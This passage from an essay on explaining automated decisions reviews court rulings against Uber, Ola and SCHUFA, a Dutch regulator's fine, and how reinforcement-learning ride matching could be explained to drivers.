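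A short explanation would have been easy to write. If Eva chose a type mainly because of uncertainty, officials could have told the traveller, "We have too few recent results from your region to know how common the virus is there." To check that uncertainty was the main reason, an official could have recalculated the score without it and seen whether the type would still have received tests. The explanation should not list age and gender, which were on the form but never affected anyone's type. It also could not explain why Eva selected this traveller over someone else from the same region, because Eva treated them alike.

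Greece also used Eva's estimates to decide which countries' travellers needed a negative test before departure. That rule cut non-essential travel from those countries by about 39%, so it probably affected more people than the tests at the border. But officials made those decisions and also considered other factors.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

The most detailed rulings on explaining automated management come from the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber and Ola there with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange.

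Drivers who sued Ola and Uber had limited success at first. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. But the court didn't accept that Uber's matching of drivers and riders was automated decision-making in the legal sense, as an Uber spokesperson pointed out in Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*.

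On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers in three rulings:

| Ruling | Drivers | What they asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2023:793 | 6 | Matching, fares and ratings |
| Uber, 2023:796 | 4 | Deactivated accounts |
| Ola, 2023:804 | 3 | Fraud probability scores, earnings profiles and the allocation of rides |

According to Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, the court treated these functions as automated decisions under Article 22: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes his list and translated passages from the rulings.

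One of those passages concerns decisions that are each small but add up to a large effect. The court looked at Uber's dynamic pricing "as a whole" and found that it affects drivers considerably, because Uber applies it to every passenger. It called the fares "successive decisions" that together determine a driver's income. The ruling is about pricing and comes from a national court, so it doesn't settle the question for the rest of the EU. But the same reasoning fits the matching of drivers with passengers at least as well, since drivers earn fares only from the rides they get.

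The court also rejected Uber's claim that its staff had made the deactivation decisions. Employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but Uber had not shown what qualifications they had, and the drivers had no chance to be heard. The court considered the review little more than symbolic. Uber maintained that its human review was meaningful and noted that the rulings covered only a few drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

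According to Metikoš's (2023) commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), the companies had to disclose the factors in each decision and their weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. They could not withhold everything as a trade secret, because a partial explanation would protect their secrets well enough.

Metikoš criticises the court for applying the right to an explanation only to fully automated decisions, since an algorithm can also play a crucial part when a person has the final say. The EU court's *SCHUFA* judgment narrowed this gap eight months later. The Platform Work Directive has also narrowed it by covering decisions that a system merely supports.

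### The Dutch fine

In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported a much larger fine. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had automatically suspended accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

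The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

Most of the case is about whether Uber could make such decisions automatically, and a better explanation would not have changed that. The case also didn't involve matching. A fixed threshold is enough to close accounts with low ratings, and the published summary gives no sign that Uber used anything like an agent that plans ahead.

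### SCHUFA's trade secrets

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed trade secrets in four cases brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their credit scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases go back to a court in Dresden. But the court's reasoning helps consumers more than that result suggests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*.

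The court held that where a score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. SCHUFA can't refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. The court also found that six higher regional courts had demanded too much proof from consumers. The court in Dresden must now examine whether each score was decisive.

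The court found parts of the claimants' requests too vague, so the claimants have to rewrite those parts. It also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. If no lender uses a score, it is hard to identify a decision to explain.

The German and Dutch courts both want to see factors and their weights, which suits a model that adds up separate effects, such as Lyft's value function. Uber's neural network has no single weight for a driver's location, because the location's effect can depend on all the other inputs. Uber could use an attribution method to produce one, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such methods can give the same score for models that respond to a change in opposite ways. For an agent like Uber's, showing how the output changes when the inputs are altered would be more useful than listing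 weights, though a court that asks for weights may not expect that answer.

### What companies send when people ask

When the six Uber drivers asked for their data, Uber gave them a general description in a PDF file, according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling. The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to grant access within a month and found that a PDF is not a structured, machine-readable format.

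Winning in court didn't produce an explanation either, at least not quickly. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber sent two of the deactivated drivers more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the factors or logic of the automated part. On 5 October 2023, the district court found that Uber had not complied. By then, penalties of €4,000 a day had built up over 146 days. The judge thought that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. ADCU was a party to the dispute, but the penalty is a matter of record.

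SCHUFA sent its four claimants considerably more. Its 2023 letters listed the stored data, every score it had passed on in the previous twelve months, and a risk rating for each type of data. The parties still dispute how much each type counted towards the score.

Some people may struggle even to request their data. In a decision on Uber, the Dutch data protection authority examined how easily drivers could reach the digital form for doing so (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023).

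These examples can't show how often companies answer well, because people who get a good answer have no reason to sue. They do show that a company can send a long reply and still leave out the reason for its decision. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that the law invites this, because controllers write the explanations themselves, they have an interest in calming people down, and the GDPR gives people no right to an *accurate* explanation. The last claim goes too far, because *Dun & Bradstreet* requires controllers to explain the procedure "actually applied", and a false account doesn't meet that standard. But Metikoš is right about the practical problem, since a driver who receives only the company's text can't check it.

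Raw data can be more useful than an explanation. Worker Info Exchange's Dutch foundation, WIE International, has brought a collective action against Uber over automated pay and ride allocation, on behalf of drivers who have worked in any of seven countries since December 2020. It used trip records it had obtained through access requests. According to the published extract of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the consultancy Oxera found that 48% of drivers in the Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the figures were 66.7% and £5,337.

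These are a claimant's provisional estimates, and drivers who request their data may not be typical. The court will have to decide whether Uber's algorithms caused the losses. Still, no one could have detected such a pattern from an explanation of a single fare or match.

### What a driver could ask about matching

None of these cases concerned a system known to use reinforcement learning. The Amsterdam rulings come closest because they covered Uber's matching, but it is unclear from Uber's blog post whether the learned value function was already in use when the drivers made their requests. The collective action also concerns ride allocation and refers to machine learning in general. If it goes ahead, it could become the first case in which a court examines a reinforcement learning agent.

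Lyft's formula shows what an explanation could look like. Suppose a ride pays $20 and ends in a district where a driver can expect to earn another $30. Driver A is downtown and very close to the rider. The system expects A to earn $28 without this ride. Driver B is a little further away in a quiet suburb, where the figure is $18. Leaving aside cancellations and small differences in time, the weights are:

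| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | 20 | 20 |
| Value of the destination | 30 | 30 |
| Value of the present location | −28 | −18 |
| Weight | 22 | 32 |

B gets the ride. Driver A, who was nearer, could receive this explanation: "We gave the ride to another driver because we expected you to find more work where you were. You would have got the ride if we had expected you to earn less than $18 there instead of $28." The table is a form of reward decomposition, and the explanation's second sentence is a counterfactual. Both use the system's own figures, so neither needs a surrogate model.

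A also learns from the explanation what to dispute. Suppose A waited an hour without a ride. The records of everyone who waited there might prove the forecast wrong, though one bad hour doesn't. If those drivers earned only $12 on average, A's weight should have been 20 + 30 − 12 = 38, and A should have got the ride. Uber already monitors its network by comparing predicted values with what drivers in similar places and times went on to earn, and a driver could ask for the result.

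A real batch contains many drivers and riders, so the platform would have to run the whole batch again to find out whether A would have got the ride. Even a driver with the highest weight for one ride may be sent to another, as in Lyft's example with the pickup times. The platform would also have to leave out anything that identifies the other drivers.

Different questions call for different methods and records:

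| The driver's question | What could answer it | What the platform must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Why did someone else get that ride? | The parts of both weights | The batch and the values at that moment |
| Would another location or car have changed the result? | Running the batch again with that change | The same, and the version of the matching program |
| What is the system trying to achieve? | A plain statement of the reward | The reward settings |
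| Was I part of an experiment? | The test schedule | The hours when each system was on |
| Why have I earned less since spring? | A comparison across many drivers and weeks | Months of matches and earnings |

Record-keeping is the main difficulty for the first two questions. Lyft's values change every few seconds, so explaining a match requires the values used at the time. Uber's matching program automatically relies less on the value function when the function's predictions get worse, so Uber would also need to record how much weight the function had in each match. A driver should ask soon and name the ride, because the German claimants' vague requests show the risk of asking about an algorithm in general.

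While Lyft was testing its system, a driver could miss a ride at 2 pm that the old system would have assigned to them, because the new one was on. A full explanation of the missed ride would have to include the test as well as the weights.

The last question matters most to drivers' incomes, and explaining a single match cannot answer it. One way to answer it is to use a behaviour measure of the kind Rachum and colleagues propose, such as the difference in hourly earnings between part-time and full-time drivers who work in the same places at the same times. This would show any gap in earnings, but not whether the agent caused it.

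Lyft and Uber switched their systems on and off partly at random, so they can compare what part-time drivers earned in each case. This could help show whether the systems caused changes in pay. One driver's records would be too few for a reliable answer, and Lyft found that most effects took two to three hours to settle. But a comparison across a large group of drivers over several weeks would show who gained from the agent and who lost.
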